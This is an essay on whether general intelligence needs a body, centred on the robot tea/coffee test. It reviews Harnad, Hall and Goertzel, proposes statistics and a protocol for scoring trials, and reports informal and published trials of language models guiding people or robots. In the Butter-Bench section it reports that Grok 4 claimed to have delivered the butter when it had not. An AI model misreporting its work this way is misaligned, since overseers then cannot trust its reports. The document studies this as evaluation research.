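The evidential claim requires only that physical tasks are hard to do well without intelligence, so someone can accept it and still think that minds without bodies are possible. Harnad's Total Turing Test is the most ambitious test of this kind. Turing's machine only has to type, but Harnad's has to do everything that real people can do with objects and other people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from the way people do it. It has to recognise a cup, pick it up and describe it, as well as talk about cups in general. It doesn't have to look human, because Harnad thought that a robot's appearance would no longer bias anyone much.

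One of Harnad's two reasons for adding the body comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room answering messages in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. People outside would think he knew Chinese, though he wouldn't understand a word, and Searle argued that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand it either. Harnad noticed that the argument fails when the machine has to see. To do everything the machine does, Searle would have to look at the objects himself instead of just receiving the signals from its cameras, and then he would see them.

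Harnad's argument is ingenious, but it concerns whether the machine has a mind, which a forecaster usually doesn't need to know. It is also somewhat at odds with his own view that no test of behaviour can guarantee a mind, because a mindless machine might behave the same way. If so, a robot might pass and still lack a mind, just as a chatbot might.

Harnad's other reason is more useful for judging what a machine can do. Many wrong theories can reproduce a small part of human behaviour, just as many wrong laws of motion could fit some objects in some situations. The more behaviour a machine has to match, the fewer ways there are to do it by a trick. *Minds, Machines and Turing* therefore orders tests by how much they require, from "toy" fragments of human ability to typed conversation, then everything a person can do outwardly with a body, and finally the workings inside. *Does Mind Piggyback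 on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* defends stopping at bodily ability. On that view, conversation is too weak a requirement, and matching the brain is too strong because nobody knows which facts about the brain matter.

Harnad's argument does not especially favour the tea test. The test involves seeing, moving and, in Hall's version, talking, but only for one errand, so he would presumably consider it a partial test. His argument is for testing a broad range of abilities, so it supports adding typed tasks to a test of making drinks as much as it supports adding physical tasks to a test of conversation.

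Brooks insisted on bodies for the more practical reason that they make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Researchers who simulate a robot's eyesight can assume that it works, but with a real camera they have to make it work. Brooks found that problems of perception and movement that had seemed trivial then became major obstacles. He admitted that researchers can still make the task too easy for a robot by simplifying the room. Hall's rule that the householder must have no tie to the team is a good defence against that.

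Typed conversation may already test for a body. *Peeking Behind the Screen* argues that only something with an essentially human body that had lived as humans do could pass a rigorous version of the ordinary Turing test, because a judge could expose anything else by its answers. The paper treats this as a fault and compares the test to one that certifies people as strong only if they can lift a rock weighing 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would be strong, but the test is useless because nobody will pass. The same complaint applies more strongly to the Total Turing Test, which would fail many people whose intelligence nobody doubts.

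### People who cannot move

Total paralysis from birth is rare, but children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, come fairly close. They may never crawl, stand or lift a full cup. Most children with the disease still have normal intelligence. They learn what cups are for, follow stories and do arithmetic. This ought not to happen if a mind could form only by moving a body around and handling things.

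Defenders of the developmental claim can reasonably reply that a paralysed child still has a living body. The child sees, hears, feels hunger and the warmth of a cup against the lips, and can usually move their eyes to look at what interests them. Other people carry the child around, and unlike the kittens in the basket, the child can often ask them to go back. The child's brain also evolved in ancestors who moved. Harnad answered a similar objection about blind people by saying that it is better to explain the normal case before the exceptions. He added that a person can lose sight and keep a mind, but that this doesn't mean anyone could build a system that only sees. He also doubted that a body could lose all its senses and still have a mind.

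The reply preserves the claim that a mind needs some sort of body, but it weakens the case for the tea test. The paralysed child has perception, feeling and company, but can't fill a kettle or carry a cup, which a robot must do to pass the test. So even if a mind has to develop through a body, it apparently doesn't have to develop through the abilities that the tea test measures.

Paralysis in adulthood is a bigger problem for the constitutive claim. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to move little more than his left eyelid. He composed a book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, in his head and dictated it by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. This is compatible with the developmental claim, since he had lived in a working body for over forty years. But if intelligence consists partly in bodily interaction, it seems to follow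 that he lost part of his intelligence along with the use of his limbs. A defender can say that he did lose one kind, in something like Winfield's sense, and kept the others. That is consistent, but then the kind he lost wasn't needed to write a good book. Or the defender can say that his eyelid and his hearing kept him in contact with the world. But then a very small amount of interaction is enough, and a chatbot exchanging messages with a user may have that much.

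The case of a remote expert is more ambiguous. A doctor on the radio can talk a ship's crew through treating an injury, though the crew may not understand the reasons for what they do. The doctor's medical knowledge evidently doesn't depend on being able to touch the patient. But the crew have to judge how hard to press, notice that the bandage is slipping and know what "just above the elbow" means without further explanation. A believer in the constitutive claim can fairly say that the doctor and the crew together make up an intelligent system with a body. The doctor also had hands while learning medicine, so the case isn't evidence against the developmental claim.

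None of these people is a problem for the evidential claim, because success at a physical task can be good evidence of intelligence even when failure is hardly any evidence against it. Bauby could not have made tea, but everyone knew that the reason had nothing to do with his intelligence. Likewise, a machine that could watch through a camera and guide any householder through making tea would fail Hall's test because it had no arms. Researchers have run trials of models directing people in this way.

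### Research mathematics without a body

A language model learns mainly from records left by people with bodies. These include many accounts of physical experiences the model has never had, such as burning one's tongue. Many models also learn from pictures, which gives them something like sight but not touch. If intelligence needed a body in a way that affected mental work, we would expect these systems to reach a limit somewhere in desk work.

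FrontierMath Tier 4 looked like a good place to find such a limit. It is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians, who aimed to make them as demanding as research. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the 50-problem tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

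The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026. It has 43 problems and was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved all the others would still have scored 58%, and the best one scored 5%. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which raises the worry that answers leaked to its models. Leaks are less of a concern with its models' earlier solution of the cycle double cover conjecture, since nobody had an answer beforehand.

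Astra's FrontierMath result counts most against the broad version of the constitutive claim, which holds that abstract thought, like walking and grasping, consists partly in bodily interaction. People may well use their bodies when they do mathematics, by sketching, gesturing and counting on their fingers, but Astra solves the problems without a body. Pfeifer and Bongard could still be right about how human thought works. The result counts against the further claim that anything that thinks must think that way.

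Success in mathematics by a system without a body weakens the developmental claim less than one might expect, because the dictionary problem matters least in mathematics. Mathematicians define their terms using other terms, so a system that knows how the terms relate can do a lot of mathematics without ever perceiving a triangle. Turing included mathematics and chess in his list of subjects for a machine without a body for similar reasons, and believers in embodiment could have accepted his list.

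Ordinary conversation is a more awkward case for the view that general intelligence needs a body. Turing suspected that learning a language depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible for a machine without them, and Harnad doubted that a machine could talk sensibly about objects it knew only from other people's descriptions. Language models now do this routinely. They can explain why a full cup is harder to carry than a half-full one, though they have never held a cup.

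One way to defend the developmental claim against this is to say that the models' words are grounded through the people who wrote the text. Those people had handled cups, and their writing about cups carries some of what they had learned. This is very plausible, but it changes the claim, which now requires only that somebody had a body at some point, as the writers did. A forecaster can then conclude that the next model probably won't need to develop in a robot body, at least to learn about anything people have written about at length.

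The other defence is that the models do not really understand what they say. That may be true, but the human-level threshold concerns what models can do, and a lack of understanding affects that only if it leads to mistakes that someone could predict in advance. General remarks about meaning are too vague to test. The developmental claim would be stronger if its defenders could name a task done at a keyboard that requires past experience of having a body and that models will go on failing. Reasoning about how objects will move or fit together is a reasonable candidate.

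None of this weakens the claim that a robot making a cup of tea in an unfamiliar house would be evidence of intelligence. Astra's mathematics is also evidence of intelligence, but we can learn very little from it about how well a system handles objects or copes with a real place, and we could learn about both from the tea test.

A body does not guarantee this sort of skill, either. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, even though investors and technology companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps many billions, on training them. Brooks has spent his career arguing for embodied intelligence, so he is unlikely to be undervaluing bodies. If he is right, robots may keep failing in kitchens because their hands are clumsy, however intelligent the models that control them become.

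## What making a drink in a strange kitchen would show, and how to score it

If engineers do build good enough hands, and a robot makes coffee in a house it has never seen, people will still disagree about what it has shown. Hall's argument, in his Foresight Institute post, runs roughly as follows:

1. Homes differ too much for anyone to program the movements in advance. A team could store details of every coffee-maker on the market, but not the movements for every combination of machine, worktop and jar.
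2. The task takes vision, speech, planning and the handling of objects, all coordinated towards one goal.
3. Nobody sets out the problems for the robot, so it has to find them as well as solve them.
4. Programming the skill by hand would cost far more than building a coffee-maker into the robot.
5. So the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn coffee-making and any similar chore.

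Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, repeated most of this in 2012 and added that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". Goertzel had sounded less sure a year earlier. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) put the coffee test at the top of a list of tests that divide researchers. Some think such a test captures the crux of general intelligence, while others think a narrow system could probably pass it. Goertzel and Wigmore wrote that the only way to find out was for a lot of people to try really hard over a long time.

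### Training on thousands of homes

Hall compared two ways of passing the test, programming the skill by hand and building a general ability to learn. A team can now also train a machine on one task in many different settings. A company that wanted only to pass the tea test could rent time in 5,000 homes, have its staff make tea in each by teleoperation (controlling the robot from a distance), and train a neural network on the recordings. It could then send the robot to a home outside the 5,000.

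The variety of kitchens is a serious obstacle for a programmer, who has to foresee it, but much less of one for the company, which is collecting variety on purpose. Most of the taps, kettles and cupboard doors in a new kitchen will resemble some that the network has already seen. Preparation also helped with driverless cars. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a car like Google's driverless one as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google built it partly through "cheats", such as mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country beforehand. Hall's rules prevent the company from mapping the test kitchen, but it can still study 5,000 others.

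Hall thought the major advance a coffee-making robot would need was the ability to coordinate so many abilities. The company needs that coordination too, but only for tea. Goertzel and Wigmore had a hypothesis about why this might be much easier. Suppose human-level intelligence needs ten components working together, and a system with only six of them can hardly do anything. Suppose also that for any single task, some simpler, specialised system beats the six-component one. Then the first robot to pass the coffee test will probably be a specialist rather than a half-built general system.

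They admitted that they had proved nothing, and language models have since counted somewhat against the idea, because they are useful at a great many tasks while still well short of human level. But the idea fits the history of chess quite well. In a 1958 passage that MIRI quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon had already wondered whether there might be a trick to chess that was like the wheel compared with the human leg, very effective and nothing like the human method. Recordings from 5,000 kitchens might similarly allow a machine to make tea well by a method unlike ours.

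The strongest part of Hall's argument is that the robot has to find the problems itself. In most AI research, people give the system a defined problem, such as finding the cup in a photograph. In a stranger's house, nobody warns the robot that the cupboard has a child lock. However, the company's staff will already have come across many such problems and recorded how they dealt with them, so the robot has to find only the ones they missed.

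A method that Turing devised as a wartime codebreaker, and that his colleague I. J. Good later published, can estimate how many new kinds of problem the next home will contain. The estimate is roughly the number of kinds that have turned up in exactly one home so far, divided by the number of homes. If the company's staff met 500 kinds of problem only once each in 5,000 homes, the next home should contain about 0.1 new kinds on average, so at most about one home in ten will contain anything new. A robot that had mastered all the familiar problems could then pass in at least nine homes out of ten without meeting a problem that its trainers hadn't already found.

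Hall's weakest premise is that cost will keep out robots specialized for the test. Nobody who just wanted coffee from a robot would program the skill by hand, but a company that wants to pass the test has a reason to, just as IBM had a reason to build Deep Blue without needing a chess player. The more attention the tea test gets, the more a pass is worth to a company looking for investors, and the less cost will deter it. The 2012 rule about using local equipment also forbids the built-in coffee-maker, which was the cheap alternative in Hall's comparison.

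His reasoning works better for a company that sells robots to households. Its customers will also want help with laundry and dishes, so training a robot only to make tea would waste money. A pass by a robot on general sale would therefore be better evidence of general learning than a pass by one built for the test.

Even if every premise holds, Hall's argument shows only that the robot could learn similar domestic chores, not that it could learn to draft a contract. In another post, the Foresight Institute's *AI*, he described the test as a simple way to sum up the complexity and adaptability a robot would need. He also thought that programmers were already close to being able to program any specific skill a typical person could learn, and that the crux was thinking and learning. Making coffee is a specific skill, so if he was right, the test is valuable only if the robot has to learn in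 order to pass, and a single pass can't show whether it did.

### Surprises

The company's robot really would be able to make tea in kitchens it had never seen. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls this data generalization, meaning good performance on new examples of a task the system was trained on. The paper argues that AGI requires task generalization, the ability to cope with an unlimited number of unexpected situations.

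It is hard to say exactly where a new example of a task ends and a new task begins. Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair, *T* = (*φ*initial, *φ*target), in which each *φ* is the set of all states of the world where certain chosen features have certain values. For making tea, the target set might contain every state in which the cup contains tea and is in the living room. If the initial set requires only that the robot is in a kitchen, then a kitchen without a kettle is another example of the same task. If it requires a kettle on the counter, a kitchen without one is the start of a different task. The definition is precise, but what counts as a new task still depends on which features someone chooses.

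Examiners can learn more by arranging for something ordinary to go wrong. The last two surprises below are adapted from examples by Peng and colleagues.

| Surprise | What a sensible visitor does | What a robot that knows only the routine might do |
|---|---|---|
| There is no kettle | Heats water in a pan or a microwave | Goes on searching |
| The cutlery drawer jams | Jiggles it, or finds a spoon on the draining board | Repeats the same pull |
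| "Make it two, and no milk in mine" | Adds water and finds another cup | Serves the original order |
| A small child asks for the sharp scissors | Refuses | Fetches them |
| Someone has left a cup at the very edge of the table | Moves it | Walks past |

None of these is decisive. A company that trained its robot in 5,000 homes, forty of them without a kettle, has already trained for that surprise, and once examiners publish a surprise, anyone can train for it. Examiners would have to invent new surprises for each trial and keep them private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its games. Peng and colleagues also want examiners to regenerate the scenes for every test.

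The most informative result is how far the success rate falls when a home contains a surprise, such as a jammed drawer. Suppose a robot passes in 57 of 60 ordinary homes (95%) but only 36 of 60 homes with a surprise (60%). Surprises can hinder people too, so the examiners should also test people who are new to the same homes. If the human rate falls only from 98% to 93%, the robot was evidently relying on everything being in its usual state.

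Examiners could also ask how the robot learned. Richard Loosemore, commenting on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, wrote that a system able to pass the Wozniak test would interest him only if it could show a history of acquiring skills up to and including making coffee. Goertzel replied that somebody could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. Learning that takes place after the team has handed over the robot would be harder to fake. The examiners could pick another chore at random, such as changing a duvet cover, and allow a week of practice, which is what Hall allowed his ten-year-old. This would test Hall's conclusion directly. A robot specialized for making tea would probably still have trouble with the new chore at the end of the week.

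A robot trained in 5,000 kitchens isn't necessarily narrow. The practice may well teach it things about drawers and liquids that help with other chores, and people have had years of practice too. But we can't tell from a pass alone whether the robot is narrow. That matters for forecasting human-level AI, though not to a care home that only wants its tea made.

### Wider sets of tasks

In a mailing-list reply that Goertzel copied beneath the 2011 post, Russell Wallace argued that a single test is of little use for measuring general intelligence, because even a top score doesn't show how many other things a system can do. He recommended a compound test of many different tasks.

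Nilsson's employment test is the widest of these. Besides housekeeping, the sample of jobs that Hall reprinted for the Foresight Institute includes roofer's helper, geographer, paralegal, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of these jobs. No single person does them all, though. MIRI's post leans towards Nilsson's test and suggests setting a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, because probably nobody could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

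A bigger problem is that the employment test doesn't distinguish one general system from many specialised machines. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job, but the fraction of jobs that machines can do would rise just as much if engineers built a special machine for each one. Adams and colleagues worry about a "big switch statement", a simple program that identifies the task and runs whichever specialised program fits. To measure generality, the employment test needs to require that one system do all the jobs, and preferably that it learn some of them during the test.

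Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students and get its degree. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, considers tests for the final achievement of human-level AGI, such as this one, relatively straightforward, and tests of partial progress much more contentious. But people can be rather loose in claiming that a robot has passed even a final test. Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reports that a robot called Bina48 took a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at a Californian university, along with 31 classmates, and received a grade of "superior quality". Bina48 took only one course, whereas the test requires a degree, and the man who taught the class had worked with the developers to prepare the robot. Hall's rule that the householder must have no connection with the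 team would have excluded him as an examiner.

Tests designed for people can also mislead when machines take them. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that their designers meant them to distinguish between people or to judge a person's fitness for something. A law exam, for example, doesn't test the everyday abilities that students can be assumed to have. Goertzel gave the example of verbal analogies. People who are good at them tend to be good at many other useful things, but the programs that could solve them reasonably well in 2011 could do nothing else useful. The tea test has the same weakness. An adult who can make tea in a strange kitchen can almost certainly make toast there too, but a robot that passes the test may not be able to.

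MIRI's post ranks the coffee test as probably easier than the college degree. That order makes sense for people, but the degree may well be easier for machines, because a student can do much of the work at a keyboard.

The AGI Roadmap paper shows how small a part of human ability the tea test covers. Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of competence, including memory, emotion, arithmetic with small numbers and understanding what other people believe. Their five sample tasks for the Wozniak coffee test fall into four of these areas: communication, movement, social interaction and reasoning. A fuller list of tasks would add perception and planning, and perhaps a few more. As a rule of thumb for systems that do well in several of the paper's scenarios, they suggest that covering 25% of the areas would be interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that AGI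 was almost there. By that standard, the paper's description of the coffee test as a "Turing test equivalent" seems generous.

They recommend a few dozen related tasks in a setting the examiners choose from a broad class, such as an arbitrary preschool rather than one the developers know about. But somebody then has to decide how much each task counts, and Goertzel pointed out on the mailing list that different weights will favor different systems. Suppose a test has ten desk tasks and ten household chores. A chatbot does nine of the desk tasks and none of the chores, while a robot does one desk task and seven chores. With equal weights, the chatbot wins by 45% to 40%. If chores count double, the robot wins by 50% to 30%, so the separate scores are more useful than either total.

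The Tong test, named after the Chinese character for "general", is a design for testing AI in simulated homes, which software can generate without limit. A system receives separate levels, from one to five, for vision, language, reasoning, motor skills, learning and values. To test values, the examiners put the system in a scene without instructions and watch what it does about, for example, a cup in a dangerous place.

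Peng and colleagues argue that the supply of tasks has to be infinite, because if *N* tasks don't make a system general, then *N* + 1 won't either. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. They accept that in practice examiners can run only a finite number of tasks, and a random sample is enough to estimate how a system would do on the rest. The simulation is a bigger drawback, because a simulated drawer jams only if somebody thought to make it jam. The platform would also supply any ability that a system lacks, so a chatbot could take the test using the platform's vision software. Real kitchens have faults that no designer had to think of, which is a good reason to keep the tea test as one item in a wider set.

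### Twelve steps in a row

A robot's task of making a cup of tea can be divided into twelve steps: get let in, find the kitchen, find the kettle, fill it, boil it, find a cup, find the tea, put it in the cup, pour the water, take out the tea bag, add milk to taste, and carry the cup to the householder. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the robot completes the whole task with probability *p*¹².

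If each step works 98% of the time, the robot makes the tea 78% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, that falls to 54%. To succeed 90% of the time, the robot needs each step to work about 99.1% of the time. A company can therefore truthfully say that its robot is 95% reliable at each step, even though it fails to make tea in nearly half of its attempts.

The steps won't be independent, because some homes are harder than others. Suppose that every step always works in 80% of homes, and that in the other 20%, which are dark and cluttered, each step works 90% of the time. The average is still 98% a step, but overall success is 86% instead of 78%. When failures cluster in difficult homes like this, the simple formula underestimates overall success. A team can also raise its score a good deal by avoiding dark and cluttered homes.

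Second attempts make an even bigger difference. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no second attempts, makes tea in 28% of homes. If it notices each failure and can try once more with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the overall rate rises to 89%. If pouring and carrying have to go right the first time, because some mistakes can't be retried, the overall rate is 73%. That is still well above the 54% for a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time but never notices its mistakes.

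Examiners should therefore record the step at which each attempt failed and whether the robot noticed. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) says a good test helps AI researchers make progress, and a bare list of passes and failures wouldn't help them much. But the steps shouldn't earn partial credit, because a robot that gets eleven right and then drops the cup hasn't made a cup of tea.

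### How many homes

One success in one home is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails in 95% of homes could still pass in the one chosen. If a robot passes in all of *n* randomly chosen homes, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05 raised to the power 1/*n*. Passing in all of twenty homes gives a bound of 86%, meaning that a robot with a lower true success rate would have less than about a 5% chance of doing so. If the robot passes in 18 of the 20, the bound falls to 72%.

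Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 straight passes. This requirement is rather harsh on good robots, because one that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing in all 59 homes. The examiners can make the trial fairer by visiting more homes and allowing a failure or two.

| Success rate to establish | Failures allowed | Homes needed | Chance that a 99% reliable robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
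| 90% | 0 | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 46 | 92% |
| 90% | 2 | 61 | 98% |
| 95% | 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 95% | 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 95% | 2 | 124 | 87% |

If the standard is Hall's practised ten-year-old, and "the vast majority of homes" means about 90%, a fair trial would cover 61 homes and allow at most two failures.

All of these figures assume a random sample of homes. Testing 61 flats with the same fitted kitchen is closer to testing one home 61 times than to testing 61 different homes. Relying on volunteers would also bias the sample, because people who invite a robot in are probably tidier than average, or at least more patient with robots.

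### A protocol

To close the gaps in Hall's rules, examiners could adopt these:

1. The examiners draw addresses at random from a stated population, such as all the homes in one country, with no two in the same building. They publish how many householders refused. The team learns each address on the day, and must not have used the home in training.
2. Nobody tidies up or buys supplies. If the householder asks for a drink that the kitchen can't provide, the robot passes by saying what is missing and making an acceptable alternative.
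3. The householder may answer questions and point, but may not touch the robot or anything it needs, or volunteer instructions. The robot may use computers elsewhere, but no person may control, correct or advise it remotely, and the examiners monitor its connection to check. They publish the number of questions it asks, because a householder who has to explain how a lid comes off is doing some of the robot's thinking.
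4. The robot has 30 minutes from knocking on the door to serving the drink. On another day, an adult who has never been in the house does the same task, and the examiners publish both times.
5. The robot passes if the householder receives the drink they asked for in another room, and the robot has hurt nobody and broken nothing.
6. The main trial covers 61 homes, and the robot may fail in two. A further 40 homes each contain one private surprise, which a human stranger also faces, and the examiners report those results separately.
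7. The team registers the trial before the first visit and describes what the robot trained on. The examiners publish every attempt, including those that the team abandoned, with unedited video and the step at which each failure happened. If the team changes the software, the count starts again.

The 30-minute limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it leaves plenty of time for a slow robot and a slow kettle. The rule about publishing every attempt matters more. The robot that manages each step 98% of the time, and so makes tea in 78% of homes, has about a 30% chance of succeeding in five homes in a row. If its makers film four sets of five visits, there is a 76% chance that at least one set will be flawless. Without the rule, they could release only that one.

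## Whether machines lack the planning or the handling

When a robot fails to make tea, a video doesn't always show whether it made a bad decision or a bad movement. A robot that pours hot water beside the cup may have misjudged where the cup was or been unable to hold the kettle steady. Researchers can try to separate the two by substituting a person for part of the machine. If a person can make tea by following a model's instructions, the model's planning was good enough for that kitchen. Researchers can also have a person control the robot, which is called teleoperation, and if the person can make tea that way, the robot's arms were good enough.

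Suppose a model's instructions succeed in 90% of homes when a person follows them, and a robot succeeds in 80% when a person controls it. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the model controlling the robot should succeed in about 72% of homes. The true figure could be much lower, though, because a person controls the movements in both trials, so neither tests whether a machine can control them. A person told to "pour the water" works out how fast to tilt the kettle, and so does a person operating the robot.

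### Coffee by instruction

Phil, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, read a remark on Reddit that robots still can't go into a new house and make a coffee. He wondered whether a language model could do it if he supplied the body, and reported the result in *Can Claude Teach Me to Make Coffee?* (2025). He stood just inside the front door of his London flat, sent a photograph to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to direct him. He would follow simple instructions, such as going through a door or pushing a button, and ask for clarification if one was too advanced.

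Claude first asked Phil where the kitchen was, and he told it to work that out. It sent him to the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom. It didn't seem to recognise all the doors in the photographs, and Phil had already walked past the kitchen door by the time he reached the living room.

In the kitchen, Claude mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle, a Thermos mug for a French press and a jar of cocoa for instant coffee, although the real coffee was next to it. It caught the cocoa mistake because it had asked for a photograph of the jar. Claude never asked to see the counter where the real kettle was, and eventually told Phil to boil the water in the saucepan. When he turned the knob on the stove and heard gas but saw no flame, Claude sensibly told him to turn it off at once. Claude then decided that he needed a lighter, but the stove had an ignition button. It also confused the back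 burner with the front one, so Phil had a flame on one and the pan on the other.

He did get a mug of black coffee, but he had helped Claude. He interpreted one muddled direction generously, which brought the kitchen door into view. He told Claude that there was no kettle in the photographs, and he moved the pan to the lit burner himself, which a robot's arms would not have done without an instruction. Claude was also lucky that every cupboard and drawer he photographed contained what it was looking for.

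Phil was most interested in how Claude kept trying to solve problems with things it had already seen, instead of looking for what else was there. It went back to doors from earlier photographs, and gave up on the kettle once it had a saucepan. A visitor would have glanced around the whole kitchen on entering, but Claude never asked for wide shots, though it could have. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* suggests a similar weakness in agents built on some of the strongest language models of March 2026. They failed at hard block-building tasks, and the post's hypothesis is that this was mainly because they explored too little.

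### What one cup of coffee can tell us

A commenter on Phil's post tried to quantify the trial with a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and looks for the length at which a system succeeds half the time. The commenter counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without help: failing to navigate between rooms, confusing the burners, and mistaking something (possibly salt) for bottles of milk. The commenter guessed that an experienced person would take about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

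If such mistakes happen at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of working for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*λt*). Three mistakes in seven minutes gives *λ* = 3/7 per minute. The chance of success is then one half when

*t* = ln 2 / *λ* = 0.693 × 7/3 ≈ 1.6 minutes.

The 95% interval that the commenter got from Claude, 33 seconds to 8 minutes, is right. Observing three random events is consistent with an average as low as 0.62 or as high as 8.77, and dividing 7 × ln 2 by each of these gives the two ends of the interval.

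At 1.6 minutes, the model would have a 5% chance of finishing the seven-minute task without a serious mistake, and at 8 minutes it would have a 54% chance. So the trial can't show whether the model would nearly always fail or succeed about half the time.

The interval also depends on the commenter's judgements about which mistakes to count. Claude might have noticed that the milk was not milk if Phil had picked it up and photographed it. Without that mistake, only two serious ones remain and the estimate rises to 2.4 minutes. The rate of mistakes is not constant either, because there is little to get wrong while the water heats. The commenter called the estimate very noisy, which seems fair.

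Readers later tried other models in their own homes.

| Model | Home | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Phil's flat, with many doors off a corridor | Coffee, after several wrong turns and some help |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A smaller, tidier apartment | Coffee, with no real mistakes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same apartment | Worse than Gemini; the reader stopped before the end |
| GPT-5.5 | A home with the kitchen next to the entrance | Coffee in six minutes; the model forgot to say that the kettle needed opening before the tap went on |
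| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | A home with an espresso machine | Both failed badly |

These are single informal trials, and some homes made the task easier than others. GPT-5.5 didn't have to find the kitchen, for example, whereas finding it was one of Sonnet's biggest problems. The readers also decided for themselves how much help to give. This evidence is too weak to rank the models, but the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 show that a model can sometimes direct a person through the task with almost no mistakes.

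Several readers blamed Claude's vision. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a study of models that take pictures as well as text, offers mixed evidence for this. On 20 questions from MMSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning across several images, GPT-6 Astra averaged 77% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59%. On 20 questions from another set, RoboSpatial, Opus scored 92% and Astra 85%. In any case, poor vision doesn't explain everything that went wrong with the espresso machine. One of the Claude models repeatedly told the reader, who owned the machine, to press a button that was not the power button. When the machine stayed off, the model suggested reporting the fault to the owner.

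What the trials most need is a human control. Directing someone from still photographs is hard for anyone. A commenter who gives technical support for industrial equipment described spending 20 minutes, with voice and video, discovering that a network cable was missing altogether. Another reader offered to play the part of Claude or of the robot, over text to keep the comparison fair, but nobody has reported doing it. If a human guide also got lost in the corridor, we should blame the photographs more than the model. (The guide should probably be British, since the reader admitted that an outsider might not recognise Douwe Egberts as coffee.)

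### One robot with different drivers

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a human control group. The study came from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in real workplaces. The models had to "pass the butter" using a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot had no arms, so people put the butter on its tray and took it off. The model chose simple actions, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message, and ordinary robot software carried them out. Three people operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

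| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has left their desk, and ask or look elsewhere | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

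People averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 37% and GPT-5 averaged 30%. The individual percentages are rough because each model had only five attempts at each task and the human scores appear to come from one attempt per person. But the overall gap is too large to be due to chance, and the robot can't have caused it because the people and the models used the same one.

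The models of 2025 had trouble with decisions even when there was almost nothing to handle. On the long route, they kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60% on that task to luck, since its robot drifted around the corner after repeated failures. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and drove to its charger six seconds later. These mistakes would matter in Hall's version of the test, where the robot has to serve the coffee in another room to a householder who may have moved.

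Claude Opus 4.1 was nevertheless useful to people working with a robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in August 2025, in which two teams of employees with no expertise in robotics tried to get a robot dog to do various tasks. The team with access to the model got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet. The model could evidently provide a good deal of information about robots, so its poor score on Butter-Bench probably reflects trouble acting on visual input.

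### A person at the controls

Butter-Bench shows that a robot without arms is good enough for deliveries if a person is driving. Making tea takes arms, and demonstrations with people in control suggest that existing robot arms can do quite a lot in a kitchen. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University showed a person cooking a three-course meal with Mobile ALOHA, a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers on a wheeled base. The operator stood just behind the robot, attached to it at the waist, and could see the food directly.

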